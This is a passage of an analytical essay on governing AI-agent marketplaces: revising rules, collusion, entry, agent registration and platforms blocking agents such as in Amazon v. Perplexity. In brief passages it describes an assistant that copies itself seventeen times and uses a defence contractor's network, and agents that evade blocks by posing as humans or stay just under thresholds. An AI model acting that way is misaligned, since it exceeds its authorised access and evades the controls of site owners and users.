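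No list of faults will settle every case in advance. The Knight Institute essay argues that general rules always leave gaps, which somebody has to fill as disputes arise. Predicting how a rule will apply therefore partly means predicting how a decision-maker will fill those gaps. The essay proposes giving agents access to authoritative classifications at the moment they act. A seller's agent could check whether 72% counts as light wear before posting the listing, which few people would bother to do for one laptop.

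### How often to change a rule

Stability also has drawbacks. The Knight Institute essay notes that communities need to deal with new behaviour and new ideas about how to govern themselves. Its examples of useful change are laws that require seat belts and laws that require businesses to serve customers of all races. Before businesses had to do so, customers could often predict that a shop would turn them away because of their race, but being able to predict it was no comfort to them.

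A simple model shows what the right interval between revisions depends on. Let each revision cost c, which includes drafting the new rule and everybody's trouble in adjusting to it. Suppose that a new rule fits the market perfectly, and that the loss from poor fit then grows by d every month. If the company revises the rule every T months, revisions cost c/T a month. The loss from poor fit climbs from 0 to dT over the interval, so it averages dT/2. The average monthly loss is therefore

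c/T + dT/2.

A longer interval saves on revisions but leaves the rule out of date for longer. The slope of the total, −c/T² + d/2, is zero at T = √(2c/d), where the loss is lowest. With invented numbers, compare a market where revisions are expensive and rules age slowly (c = 8, d = 1) with one where revisions are cheap and rules age fast (c = 2, d = 4):

| Time between revisions | Loss with c = 8, d = 1 | Loss with c = 2, d = 4 |
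|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.5 | 4 |
| 2 months | 5 | 5 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8.5 |

The best interval is four months in the slow market and one month in the fast one. At these intervals, each market loses 4 a month, so a fast-changing market need not be worse off. Using the other market's interval more than doubles the loss in either market.

Agents probably make d large. An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and agents that learn where a fixed threshold lies can stay just under it. It's less clear that they make c small. An agent can read a new rule before every trade, as the agents in the collusion experiment read a notice before every round. But if small changes in wording can change what a language model does, a careful operator has to retest its agent after each revision. Principals also have to decide whether they still want to trade on the new terms. These arguments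 aren't enough to estimate c or d for a real agent market, so the comparison with the fast market is a guess.

Consulting people makes each revision more burdensome. If a vote raises c from 2 to 18 in the fast market, the best interval grows to three months and the lowest possible loss triples, from 4 to 12. This is a real drawback of democratic participation, though the model counts only the burden of the vote, not its benefits. The site could reduce the loss by splitting the rule. Buyers and sellers might vote once a year on what counts as a wrong and how large a penalty may be, and staff could adjust the list of faults each month within those limits.

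The model leaves out how people respond to the interval. A seller who expects a rule to last may buy a battery tester, while a dishonest one may put the same effort into fooling the tester. Some choices also become harder to reverse as people build on them, so c can grow with time. Participants can often cope with frequent change if they can foresee how it will happen. The Knight Institute essay observes that when legislatures and courts follow known procedures, they can change the law without disrupting most of life.

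### Scripts and disclosure

A rule can also be too rigid in what it prescribes on any given day. A company might let agents negotiate freely within limits, or make them follow a set sequence of steps. A 2026 simulation in *Harvard Business Review*, which Infobae reprinted in Spanish, suggests that a set sequence may hinder the agents, even though it looks more predictable.

The researchers simulated AI agents that represented firms on both sides of a business market and tried to set up deals. They varied how much commercially relevant information the firms disclosed, how much the agents could decide for themselves, whether agents could see one another's reputations, and how rigid their interaction protocol was.

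Of the four, only disclosure helped consistently, because agents with more information were better at arranging workable exchanges. Greater autonomy helped mainly in the late stages, when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it. Visible reputations made agents more likely to engage with a counterpart and propose an exploratory meeting. The structured protocol reduced progress in the early and middle stages. The paper concludes that rules built to reassure and discipline human participants don't work the same way for agents.

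It's hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the article gives no number of runs, effect sizes or model names. Readers can't tell whether the protocol prevented a few deals or most of them. The article also doesn't report whether firms could disclose false information, which is the main problem on the laptop site. Less early progress doesn't necessarily mean worse deals, since a protocol that weeded out bad matches early would have the same effect. The article's other figure comes from an exploratory survey of 55 executives who work on finding business customers. Only 45% agreed that their company was ready for a market where agents generate or accept sales leads, but the survey measured how ready they felt and didn't test protocols.

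Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, similarly lists putting boundaries above scripts among its principles for commerce between agents. The ledger in the mining settlement worked this way, because it rejected invalid acts without prescribing what agents should do next. But giving agents more information didn't always help. When agents competed for the same resource, those given a specific reason for each rejection completed 16 accepted acts per run, while those given only a generic failure signal completed 24. Marsden and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, and the agents given reasons had no built-in way to use them, so the result may not apply to agents that can read the reasons.

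Overall, the evidence weakly supports making rules predictable by telling agents where the limits are and what they're dealing with, while letting them choose their own steps.

### Who gains when behaviour is predictable

Others can plan against an agent whose behavior they can predict. Suppose a buyer's agent always opens at $400 for a laptop and then accepts the midpoint between its offer and the seller's. A seller who asks $500 gets $450, but one who has noticed the pattern can ask $600 and get $500. If all 900 buyers on the site use the same agent and each buys one laptop at the higher price, together they pay $45,000 more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out more generally that, in procurement, agents let a firm bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a person's time, which spreads both the gains and any systematic errors over many more deals.

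*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services such as repairs, where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. An expert who earns more on the expensive repair has a reason to recommend it, so a shrewd customer would look at the expert's profit on each option. The customers in the study were language-model agents, and they seem to have looked mostly at the price. When they dealt with experts repeatedly, they readily entered the market once prices were low enough, and the experts got away with widespread fraud.

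Customers did better in some respects, with lower prices and a generally more efficient market than in earlier results from people. But institutions such as reputation systems had less predictable effects than they did with people, which makes it harder to foresee what rules copied from human markets will do.

Sellers already have some idea of what shopping agents will do. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, a report by the venture capital firm a16z, covers 11,307 completed runs of four such agents, which the firm tested with a commercial partner. When one agent picked a product, at least one other picked it too 73% of the time. Agents choosing between two particular hairdryers with no further instructions took the cheaper one 91% of the time. The report also advises sellers on how to become the default pick. Much of that advice is harmless, such as describing a product's strengths more precisely,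 but a seller who knows that agents rely on price and reviews also knows that fake reviews would increase sales.

Agents can also exploit rules they know. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where a buyer's rating can become public only after a fixed delay. If the delay is three rounds, a seller who knows this can cheat three rounds of buyers before the first bad rating appears. The market's operator can shorten the delay, or publish the penalty and choose at random which listings to inspect. Either is better than hiding the rule, which would leave honest sellers guessing as well.

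Predictable prices bring a different danger, because they help sellers collude. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per period when both charge a high price. A seller who secretly undercuts the other earns almost 10 per period until its rival notices, and then competition leaves both with nothing. Keeping the high price is worth 5/(1 − δ), where δ is again the value today of a dollar next period. If the rival notices after one period, cheating is worth 10, so collusion holds if δ is at least 0.5. If the rival takes two periods to notice, cheating is worth 10 + 10δ, and δ must be at least 0.71.

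Collusion is easier to sustain when sellers catch cheating quickly, and steady, visible prices help them do so. A price cut stands out when prices hardly move, but it could be mistaken for a clearance sale when they change often. Agents that check each other's prices every minute make the periods very short, which pushes the discount factor δ close to 1.

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year and argues that the published figures had helped the firms to coordinate.

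On the laptop site, this is a reason to publish the list of faults and the penalties but to be cautious about giving every seller a live feed of the others' prices. Buyers need to compare prices, though, and a seller's agent can usually see whatever a buyer's agent sees by posing as a buyer. A more dependable check on two colluding sellers may be a third seller outside the arrangement who can undercut them both, provided that new sellers can enter the market.

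## Freedom of entry, and why it depends on identity

A third seller can undercut two colluding sellers only if it can enter the market and is independent of them. Where anyone can open an account in a minute, the newcomer may be one of the two under another name. Free entry is therefore more valuable when people can tell who has entered, but identity checks require newcomers to spend money or time, or give up privacy.

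### Who is entering

A developer enters a market by offering a new agent or the model behind one, a user enters by putting an agent to work, and the agent itself enters when a running copy gains access. Rules can admit one of them and exclude another. If the laptop site accepts only agents from five approved companies, any shopper can use it, but a start-up can't offer those shoppers a better agent. If the site instead allows one agent per person, it limits the number of agents, but developers and shoppers can still enter freely. eBay's ban on buy-for-me agents still lets people who use those agents shop by hand, though that doesn't settle whether platforms should have the power to impose such bans.

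Restrictions on people should carry more weight than restrictions on copies. A shopper who can't enter loses something, and so does the founder of the start-up. But a firm that already has an agent on the site may lose nothing if it can't add a thousandth copy, unless the copies do work that one agent couldn't. A rule can therefore be quite strict about copies and still leave people a lot of freedom.

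Access can also be partial. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, divides the boundary between human and AI economies into six gates: legal recognition, financial services, digital platforms, the physical world, scarce inputs such as computing power, and the labour market. Each can be open, closed or conditional on an agent's properties. An agent that can browse listings but can't make a payment can't usefully take part in the laptop trade. The gates also affect one another, since a bank account is riskier if the agent holding it can earn money and use it to rent more computing power. Donnat puts the legal gate first because the law has to settle who counts as a party to a sale before anyone can attach conditions to that party.

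### What open entry is worth

Free entry keeps prices down and lets new ideas into the market when established firms do not want to replace a product that still sells well. Agents may strengthen competition. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could make searching easier, and an agent that compares a hundred sellers can find one its user has never heard of. But an agent that relies on reviews will still pass over a seller that has none.

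Governments often justify barriers to entry as protection against bad products. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, tested this justification with data from 85 countries. They counted the procedures a new firm had to complete before it could operate legally, and measured the official time and cost involved. Canada required two procedures, and the Dominican Republic required 21.

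Djankov and colleagues found that countries with heavier regulation of entry had more corruption and larger unofficial economies. Those countries did not have better goods, as they should have if officials were screening out bad firms. Countries with more democratic and limited governments regulated entry more lightly. The evidence fits the view that these rules mainly benefit politicians and bureaucrats, for example because each extra permit is another chance to ask for a bribe.

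A comparison between countries can't show that entry rules caused the corruption, since corrupt officials may write more rules. Even the countries with the lightest rules made firms register. The study is therefore good evidence against slow and expensive procedures, but much weaker evidence against a cheap register. The larger unofficial economies suggest a risk for agent markets, where people who find registration too expensive may run their agents without it.

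Free entry can also attract too many firms. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* how this happens when each firm pays a fixed cost to set up. A newcomer counts every sale it makes as a gain, including sales it takes from existing firms. Society gains little from those transferred sales, but it pays another set-up cost.

For illustration, suppose identical chargers cost nothing to make, but each seller pays $100 to set up. The price is 80 − Q dollars, where Q is the total number of chargers offered. With n sellers, each does best by offering 80/(n + 1) chargers, given what the others offer. The price is then 80/(n + 1) dollars, and each seller earns (80/(n + 1))² dollars before its set-up cost. New sellers enter until that amount falls to $100, which happens when there are seven sellers.

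| Sellers | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit after set-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $800 | $1,500 | $2,300 |
| 3 | $20 | $1,800 | $900 | $2,700 |
| 7 | $10 | $2,450 | $0 | $2,450 |

The total is highest with three sellers, so free entry brings in four too many, but buyers do best with seven. The advantage of three also depends on the sellers competing, which is less certain when there are so few. If they colluded on the $40 price, the total would fall to $2,100, lower than with either free entry or a single seller. Each of the three earns $300 under a limit and nothing without one, so they have good reason to lobby for a limit whether or not it helps anyone else.

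The waste also shrinks as set-up costs fall. With a set-up cost of $1, free entry brings in 79 sellers when 17 or 18 would be best, but the lost value is under 2% of the best possible total, down from about 9%. Setting up another agent is often cheap, so this form of waste is a fairly weak reason to restrict entry to agent markets.

The result also depends on what newcomers sell and how they affect existing firms. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, a study of 135 American metropolitan markets, notes that lower prices or more variety can offset the business newcomers take from existing firms. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) found that too few firms enter when each newcomer leads existing firms to produce more. A young marketplace might work this way if each new seller attracts buyers who also visit the others, in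 which case limiting entry would worsen the shortage of sellers.

### What copying changes

All of this assumes that seven sellers are seven separate parties. Because operators can run many copies of an agent, one party may be behind all seven. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can guarantee that only one copy of an agent is running unless the agent is tied to particular hardware. Existing tools can identify each running program on a company's computers, even among thousands of identically configured ones. These tools can confirm that a trusted program is running, but not what it will do next.

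Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work like a common password. If one of the agents sharing a key makes a bad purchase, its owner may struggle to work out which one it was.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. John Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large network can rule out such attacks only under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources.

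If each of the laptop site's 1,000 accounts has a vote on the deposit, somebody who opens 1,001 more can outvote everyone else. A seller could also pose as a crowd of buyers and post false complaints about an honest rival, so that real buyers boycott it. And two sellers that appear to compete may belong to the same person. Charging for accounts makes all this more expensive, but it favours the rich. At $5 an account, the 1,001 votes cost $5,005, which a large seller might pay to vote in a deposit that keeps newcomers out.

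In theory, copying could do much greater damage. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can either produce goods for people or make more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than ordinary ones are replaced. If nobody can perfectly tell the mutants from the others, they spread until machines make only more machines and people have nothing left to consume. The model is of a simplified economy and isn't a forecast of what agents will do, but it shows that identification can mean more than knowing who owns a machine, because a mutant's owner could register it under a correct name and address.

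### The price of a new name

A cheat can also escape a boycott by coming back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among internet users. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, people distrust both, and beginners at first have to accept poor treatment from those with good reputations. On the laptop site, a new seller might have to sell at a discount for several months.

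Dues deter cheating because a cheat who starts again under a new name owes them again, but honest newcomers owe them too. Friedman and Resnick modeled a large number of players who are repeatedly paired at random, have finite lives, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no equilibrium in this model supports significantly more cooperation than one with dues.

If nobody ever made mistakes, a community could welcome newcomers and merely threaten to distrust them all after a betrayal. In a large population where people do make mistakes, somebody appears to betray a partner in almost every round, so the community would have to distrust newcomers nearly all the time.

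Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but shuts out those who would gain little from joining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cheating adds 4 to a seller's earnings now, is always discovered, and forces the seller to re-enter next period at a fee F. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fee costs 0.9F in today's terms, so cheating stops being profitable once F reaches 4/0.9, or about 4.44.

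An honest newcomer who expects to earn 1 per period indefinitely values entry at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and will pay the fee. One who plans to stay for three periods values it at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and will not enter. With these numbers, entry is worth the fee only to those who will stay for at least six periods. The fee therefore keeps out the student with two laptops to sell, even though she never meant to cheat anyone.

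The fee also fails to deter sellers who are about to leave, because they can take the extra 4 and never pay to come back. A refundable deposit of 4.44 works better, because a departing seller who cheats loses it. An honest seller who stays for three periods gets it back. Going without the money meanwhile costs her 4.44 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 1.20, which is less than the 2.71 she expects to earn. Entry is now worthwhile for her if she has 4.44 to spare and trusts whoever judges complaints.

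If nobody could replace their name, the payment would be unnecessary. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to use encryption to give each person one free identifier without revealing who holds which. A seller who expected to stay for good would then give up 0.9 × 10 = 9 in future earnings by cheating to gain 4. But the three-period seller gives up at most 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so a permanent ban won't deter her. She needs to have something else to lose, such as money that a court could award to the buyer, and for that her name has to be traceable to a real person.

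Freedom of entry depends on identity mainly because registration can be nearly free only if buyers can trace a cheat afterwards. Where agents can discard their names, the price of a new name has to serve as the penalty for cheating, so it must be high, and honest newcomers have to pay it too.

### Three ways to register an agent

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes public, durable and traceable identification for agents. Companies already have to register an address and name someone who will accept legal papers for them, so a person with a claim doesn't have to track down the shareholders. If lawmakers make an agent's user or developer liable, a similar register would link the agent to that person or business. Private registers can help, but Hadfield argues that they can't deal with harm to third parties, who never joined them.

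Under her proposal for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, developers would have to register their models, and commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check the registration. She also argues that if the law requires anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, cancelling that registration works as an "off-switch", because the agent can no longer do business. The government could use it against agents that had broken the law or whose training fell short of legal requirements.

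*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with a harder case. In 2030, a user asks an assistant to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it isn't clear whether the copies counted as one agent or seventeen.

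Their answer is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every action on its behalf must carry a digital certificate, and the AI that holds the main key can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the certificate as the company's act. A buyer with a faulty laptop would then need to identify only the A-corp, however many copies of an AI took part in the sale.

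Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that take public-facing actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. People who shop for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance and health care. The argument against a purely voluntary scheme is persuasive. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to choose a registered one, and some businesses would rather not know whom they're dealing with.

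Limited liability is a weakness of the A-corp because owners can normally lose only what they put in. If cheating is worth 4 and the company holds 1, the owner can cheat, let the company collapse and set up another. Courts can sometimes make owners of underfunded companies pay, and Arbel and colleagues want them to be tough about this. Public ownership records should also help, because a buyer could see that the same person owned a company that failed last month.

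Public records reduce owners' privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can check without learning everything about the customer. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners. If anyone can look up the owner from the company's number, the comparison doesn't hold. A register open only to courts and investigators would protect owners' privacy better, but buyers would lose an easy way to spot repeat offenders.

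*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a defined legal object and offers legal protections as a reason to join. Full registration requires a surety bond to pay claims and a contract that settles how the parties will resolve disputes. Werbach expects the information in the register to support an insurance market, so that the scheme could sustain itself without a government mandate.

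The proposals differ in who could remove an agent. The state would control Hadfield's off-switch. It could also seize an A-corp's assets or dissolve it, while the holder of the A-corp's main key could withdraw permissions from individual agents. Werbach would use a blockchain, a shared record that no single body has to run, so the power to remove an agent would depend on the blockchain's built-in rules. Arbel and colleagues consider a blockchain a poor fit for A-corps because its designers meant it to work anonymously and without government.

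| Proposal | Who stays out | Who can revoke | Cost to a small entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of agents | Agents with no traceable responsible party; later, any that fail legal requirements | The state | Filing details, plus the cost of meeting any later requirements |
| A-corp | Agents with no identifiable human owner | The state can dissolve the company; the key-holder can withdraw an agent's permissions | Registering and funding a company |
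| Three-tier register | Few at the basic level; at the full level, those who can't provide a bond | Depends on the register's rules | Low at the basic level; a bond at the full level |

The student with two laptops could probably manage an identifier and an address for legal papers, but not setting up and funding an A-corp for two sales a year. Arbel and colleagues count the cost as an advantage because it discourages people from creating a separate company for every agent, but it would also discourage her. She could still sell by hand, but at a disadvantage against sellers whose agents can negotiate all night. A tiered register could spare her the expense of an A-corp if small sales required only the basic level.

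### When a register becomes a guild

Registers have often served to keep people out. Hadfield recounts how medieval rulers gave merchant guilds exclusive rights to particular trades, and the guilds kept records of the people they authorised to trade in a given place. Controlling entry let members profit from the lack of competition, and rulers received taxes and political support in return. The work of Djankov and colleagues would lead one to expect this arrangement, and AI companies could try to recreate it by helping to write the conditions for registering an agent.

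Hadfield's history also includes registers with other purposes. Land registers let owners borrow against their property, and vehicle registers assign each car a unique number. Company registration became more open. Forming a company in Britain generally took a royal charter or an act of Parliament until 1844, when the Joint Stock Companies Act let people register one if they met published conditions. Founders didn't need approval from the companies already in business, whereas a guild's list recorded whom its members had agreed to admit.

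An agent register can preserve freedom of entry if it records newcomers without judging whether the market needs them. The registrar would have to accept anyone who supplies the required details and charge only what it costs to keep the record. Existing firms would have no say over applications. Revocation is harder to make safe, because it is both a useful penalty for fraud and an easy way to remove a competitor. Publishing the grounds for revocation and allowing appeals to a court would reduce this danger, though a small firm might run out of money before it won its appeal.

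The requirements may also grow. Hadfield presents registration as infrastructure that governments can build later rules on, including rules about how developers train agents. Each new rule might be sensible, but together they could turn a simple record into a licence that only large developers can afford. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* warns that broad pre-release requirements would burden smaller developers. It describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to add duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure. A register could follow the same approach, so that an agent that haggles over laptops would have to file little more than a name and address.

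Penalties for failing to check an agent's registration could also restrict entry. A shop that earns a few dollars per sale but risks a fine for dealing with an unregistered agent may accept only agents from companies it knows. A small developer could then enter legally, but most shops would turn its agents away. A quick, free way to check any registration would help, as would a rule protecting shops that rely on the result.

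### A restriction on some that shut out everyone

A US government order in June 2026 showed what can happen when a restriction depends on an identity check that doesn't exist. Anthropic had just released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using them, citing an alleged way around their security features, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the ban as applying "whether inside or outside the United States".

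CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers the order didn't target. Biometric Update reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days. A shutdown like this also affects agent markets, because an agent that runs on a disabled model stops working unless its operator can replace the model.

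Anthropic already used identity checks to control access to advanced capabilities through a programme called Project Glasswing, but it had no nationality check that covered all its customers. None of the three kinds of agent register would necessarily have provided one, because a responsible party's name and address don't establish citizenship. A registered American company may employ foreigners, and the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

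Such controls would have spared American customers the 18-day shutdown, but they would also have made the order easier to impose. A shutdown that affects everyone gives American voters and businesses a reason to object, while an accurate ban would have affected only foreign nationals, who can't vote in American federal elections. Once firms can exclude people by nationality with little disruption to other customers, governments may ask them to do so more often.

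So the case doesn't show that more identity data always makes entry freer. A credential could help protect privacy by confirming that a user belongs to a permitted group without revealing a name or passport number, but people outside the group still couldn't enter. On the laptop site, the buyer of a faulty machine needs to know whom to sue. The seller's nationality adds little to that, and recording it would make it easier to exclude honest sellers for reasons unrelated to how they trade.

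## Whether platforms may shut agents out

A shop can refuse an agent even when it knows exactly who owns the agent. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers using Muse to shop saw a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". They could still shop on Amazon by hand, so the dispute is over whether a person allowed to use a service may also send an agent to use it.

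### How a platform keeps agents out

A website can post a file that asks automated visitors to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. It can also watch for signs of a program, such as requests that arrive faster than anyone could click, and make visitors prove they are human. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* how these defences weakened once agents could operate ordinary browsers, since an agent in a customer's browser looks much like the customer. Developers and platforms now keep trying to outdo each other, and platforms have also turned to the law.

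A platform's simplest legal tool in the United States is a contract. Customers accept terms of service when they open an account, and those terms can ban automated access. If a customer breaks the ban, the platform can close the account or go to court.

Computer-misuse law is more severe because it can make unwanted access a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorization, and a customer's permission may not count as authorization. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company whose users had given it their Facebook login details. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could revoke such a company's access even if users had consented to it.

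Platforms can also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with movable property, such as a server. In 2000, a federal court stopped an auction-comparison site from using a program that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. To rely on trespass, a platform has to show harm or a reasonable expectation of it, as Pattison and colleagues note, whereas to rely on its terms of service it mainly needs the right clause.

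### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, alleging that the assistant posed as a human shopper using Google Chrome, got around Amazon's blocks and exposed customers to attackers. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* reports that Amazon also complained of having to filter out the assistant's ad views. Perplexity answered that its users had authorised the assistant. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also said Amazon was really protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs".

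On 9 March 2026, a federal judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that an agent may break the law by entering accounts when the website's owner objects, even if the user has given permission. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

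*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and that word covers people and organisations. The court considered the assistant a tool, so it couldn't be the one who accessed Amazon. Perplexity didn't access Amazon either, because users reached the site through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

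The judges limited this ruling to computer-misuse law and the facts before them. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. This may leave customers in a weaker position than the developer. Amazon would probably lose a hacking claim against Perplexity, but it might close the account of a shopper who uses Comet.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in a comment below McCarthy's post that if any site can enforce an access rule by contract, people may unknowingly break one during an ordinary day online. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that sites need some power to turn visitors away to stop attacks.

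Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a judge had narrowed the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. If the iPhone and iPad version accesses Amazon differently, the August ruling may not protect it.

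### Three principles for access

The August ruling depended on what "access" means in one statute, so it gives little guidance on whether shops should be able to refuse agents. A few weeks earlier, Pattison and colleagues had called for a public debate on that question before platforms and developers settled it privately. They offered three principles to guide the debate.

Under the delegation principle, someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and a platform that wants to block the agent has to justify doing so.

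Under the transparency principle, platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the principals who authorised them. But where a person could have browsed anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

Under proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, which it can establish from past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must suit its aim, go no further than necessary and do more good than harm. A platform may restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, but not to trap customers' data or hold off a rival.

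Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If identification is the problem, Amazon could admit Muse once it identifies itself, which would be less restrictive than a ban. But Amazon's spokesperson also said that agents should respect a shop's decision about "whether or not to participate". On that view, Amazon could turn away an agent that met every security requirement, whereas under proportional restriction it would need a further reason to do so.

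Developers have little reason to make their agents identify themselves unless platforms admit some of the agents that do. In an invented example, a developer earns $1 for each completed order. Agents that pose as human shoppers complete 70% of their orders, and hiding costs the developer $0.20 per attempt in engineering and legal risk. Hiding therefore earns $0.50 per attempt on average, after costs, while an agent that identifies itself earns nothing if the shop blocks all such agents. If the shop lets through more than half of the orders from identified agents, the developer earns more by being open. A blanket ban can therefore undermine order by rewarding developers whose agents evade it.

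### From "I may" to "my agent may"

The case for delegation runs roughly as follows:

1. The user is entitled to use the service.
2. Someone who acts through an authorised delegate exercises her own entitlement, so the delegate doesn't need a separate one.
3. An AI agent can be such a delegate if it does only what the user has authorised and keeps to the limits that bind the user.
4. Platforms may stop people from lending their access to other people, who would otherwise have had to pay. An AI agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a customer, so this reason doesn't apply to it.
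5. A platform that blocks the agent therefore restricts the user, and needs to justify that.

Amazon could contest the first premise. If a customer's entitlement comes from Amazon's terms, and those terms exclude agents, then she was only entitled to shop there herself. Pattison and colleagues answer that an agent is like a browser, and a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone chooses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the groups that backed Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The comparison is good, but it concerns what the terms should be allowed to exclude. Delegation alone can't establish that, so the argument needs a separate reason to limit what platforms may put in their contracts.

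The second premise is true of many entitlements but not all. A student who may sit an exam may not send her tutor to sit it, and a support group may want to hear from its members rather than their software. Pattison and colleagues make an exception for online spaces of this kind. A shop, by contrast, can sell a laptop without the customer's personal attention, though it may have planned to sell that attention to advertisers.

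Premise four leaves out the agent's developer, which can earn fees and collect valuable data even though the agent may get nothing for itself. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a lawsuit of 27 November 2026 which alleges that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages users visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the allegation. Pattison and colleagues hold that an agent exceeds its authority if it gathers training data for its developer while working for the user. That covers secret collection, but a user might knowingly agree to share data in return for a cheaper agent. The developer would then profit from access to Amazon without the agent exceeding its authority.

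Even if the argument works for one agent, it can fail for a million. Suppose a city has a million diners and a million restaurant tables, and anyone may book several tables and cancel for free until an hour before dinner. Booking five tables is tedious, so few people do it, but an agent can do it in seconds. If every agent tries to book five so that its user can choose later, each is doing only what its user is entitled to do, but the first 200,000 agents take every table and the other 800,000 diners find nothing. An hour before dinner, those agents cancel the bookings their users don't want, and 800,000 tables come free.

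Free cancellation at restaurants was harmless because few people took the trouble to exploit it, so nobody had needed to write down a limit on bookings. Agents remove that trouble. Although each diner is allowed to book five tables, that doesn't mean all diners are allowed to do so at once.

The restaurants could solve the problem without banning agents by limiting each diner to one open booking. The limit would also restrict people who book by hand and never caused any trouble, and restaurants could enforce it only if they could tell which agents act for the same diner. Pattison and colleagues can accept such a limit, since they argue for a presumption of access and not an unconditional right. Users can reasonably ask to send agents on the same terms as everyone else, but they can't expect those terms to stay as generous as they were when people did everything by hand.

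### Do the platforms' reasons hold up?

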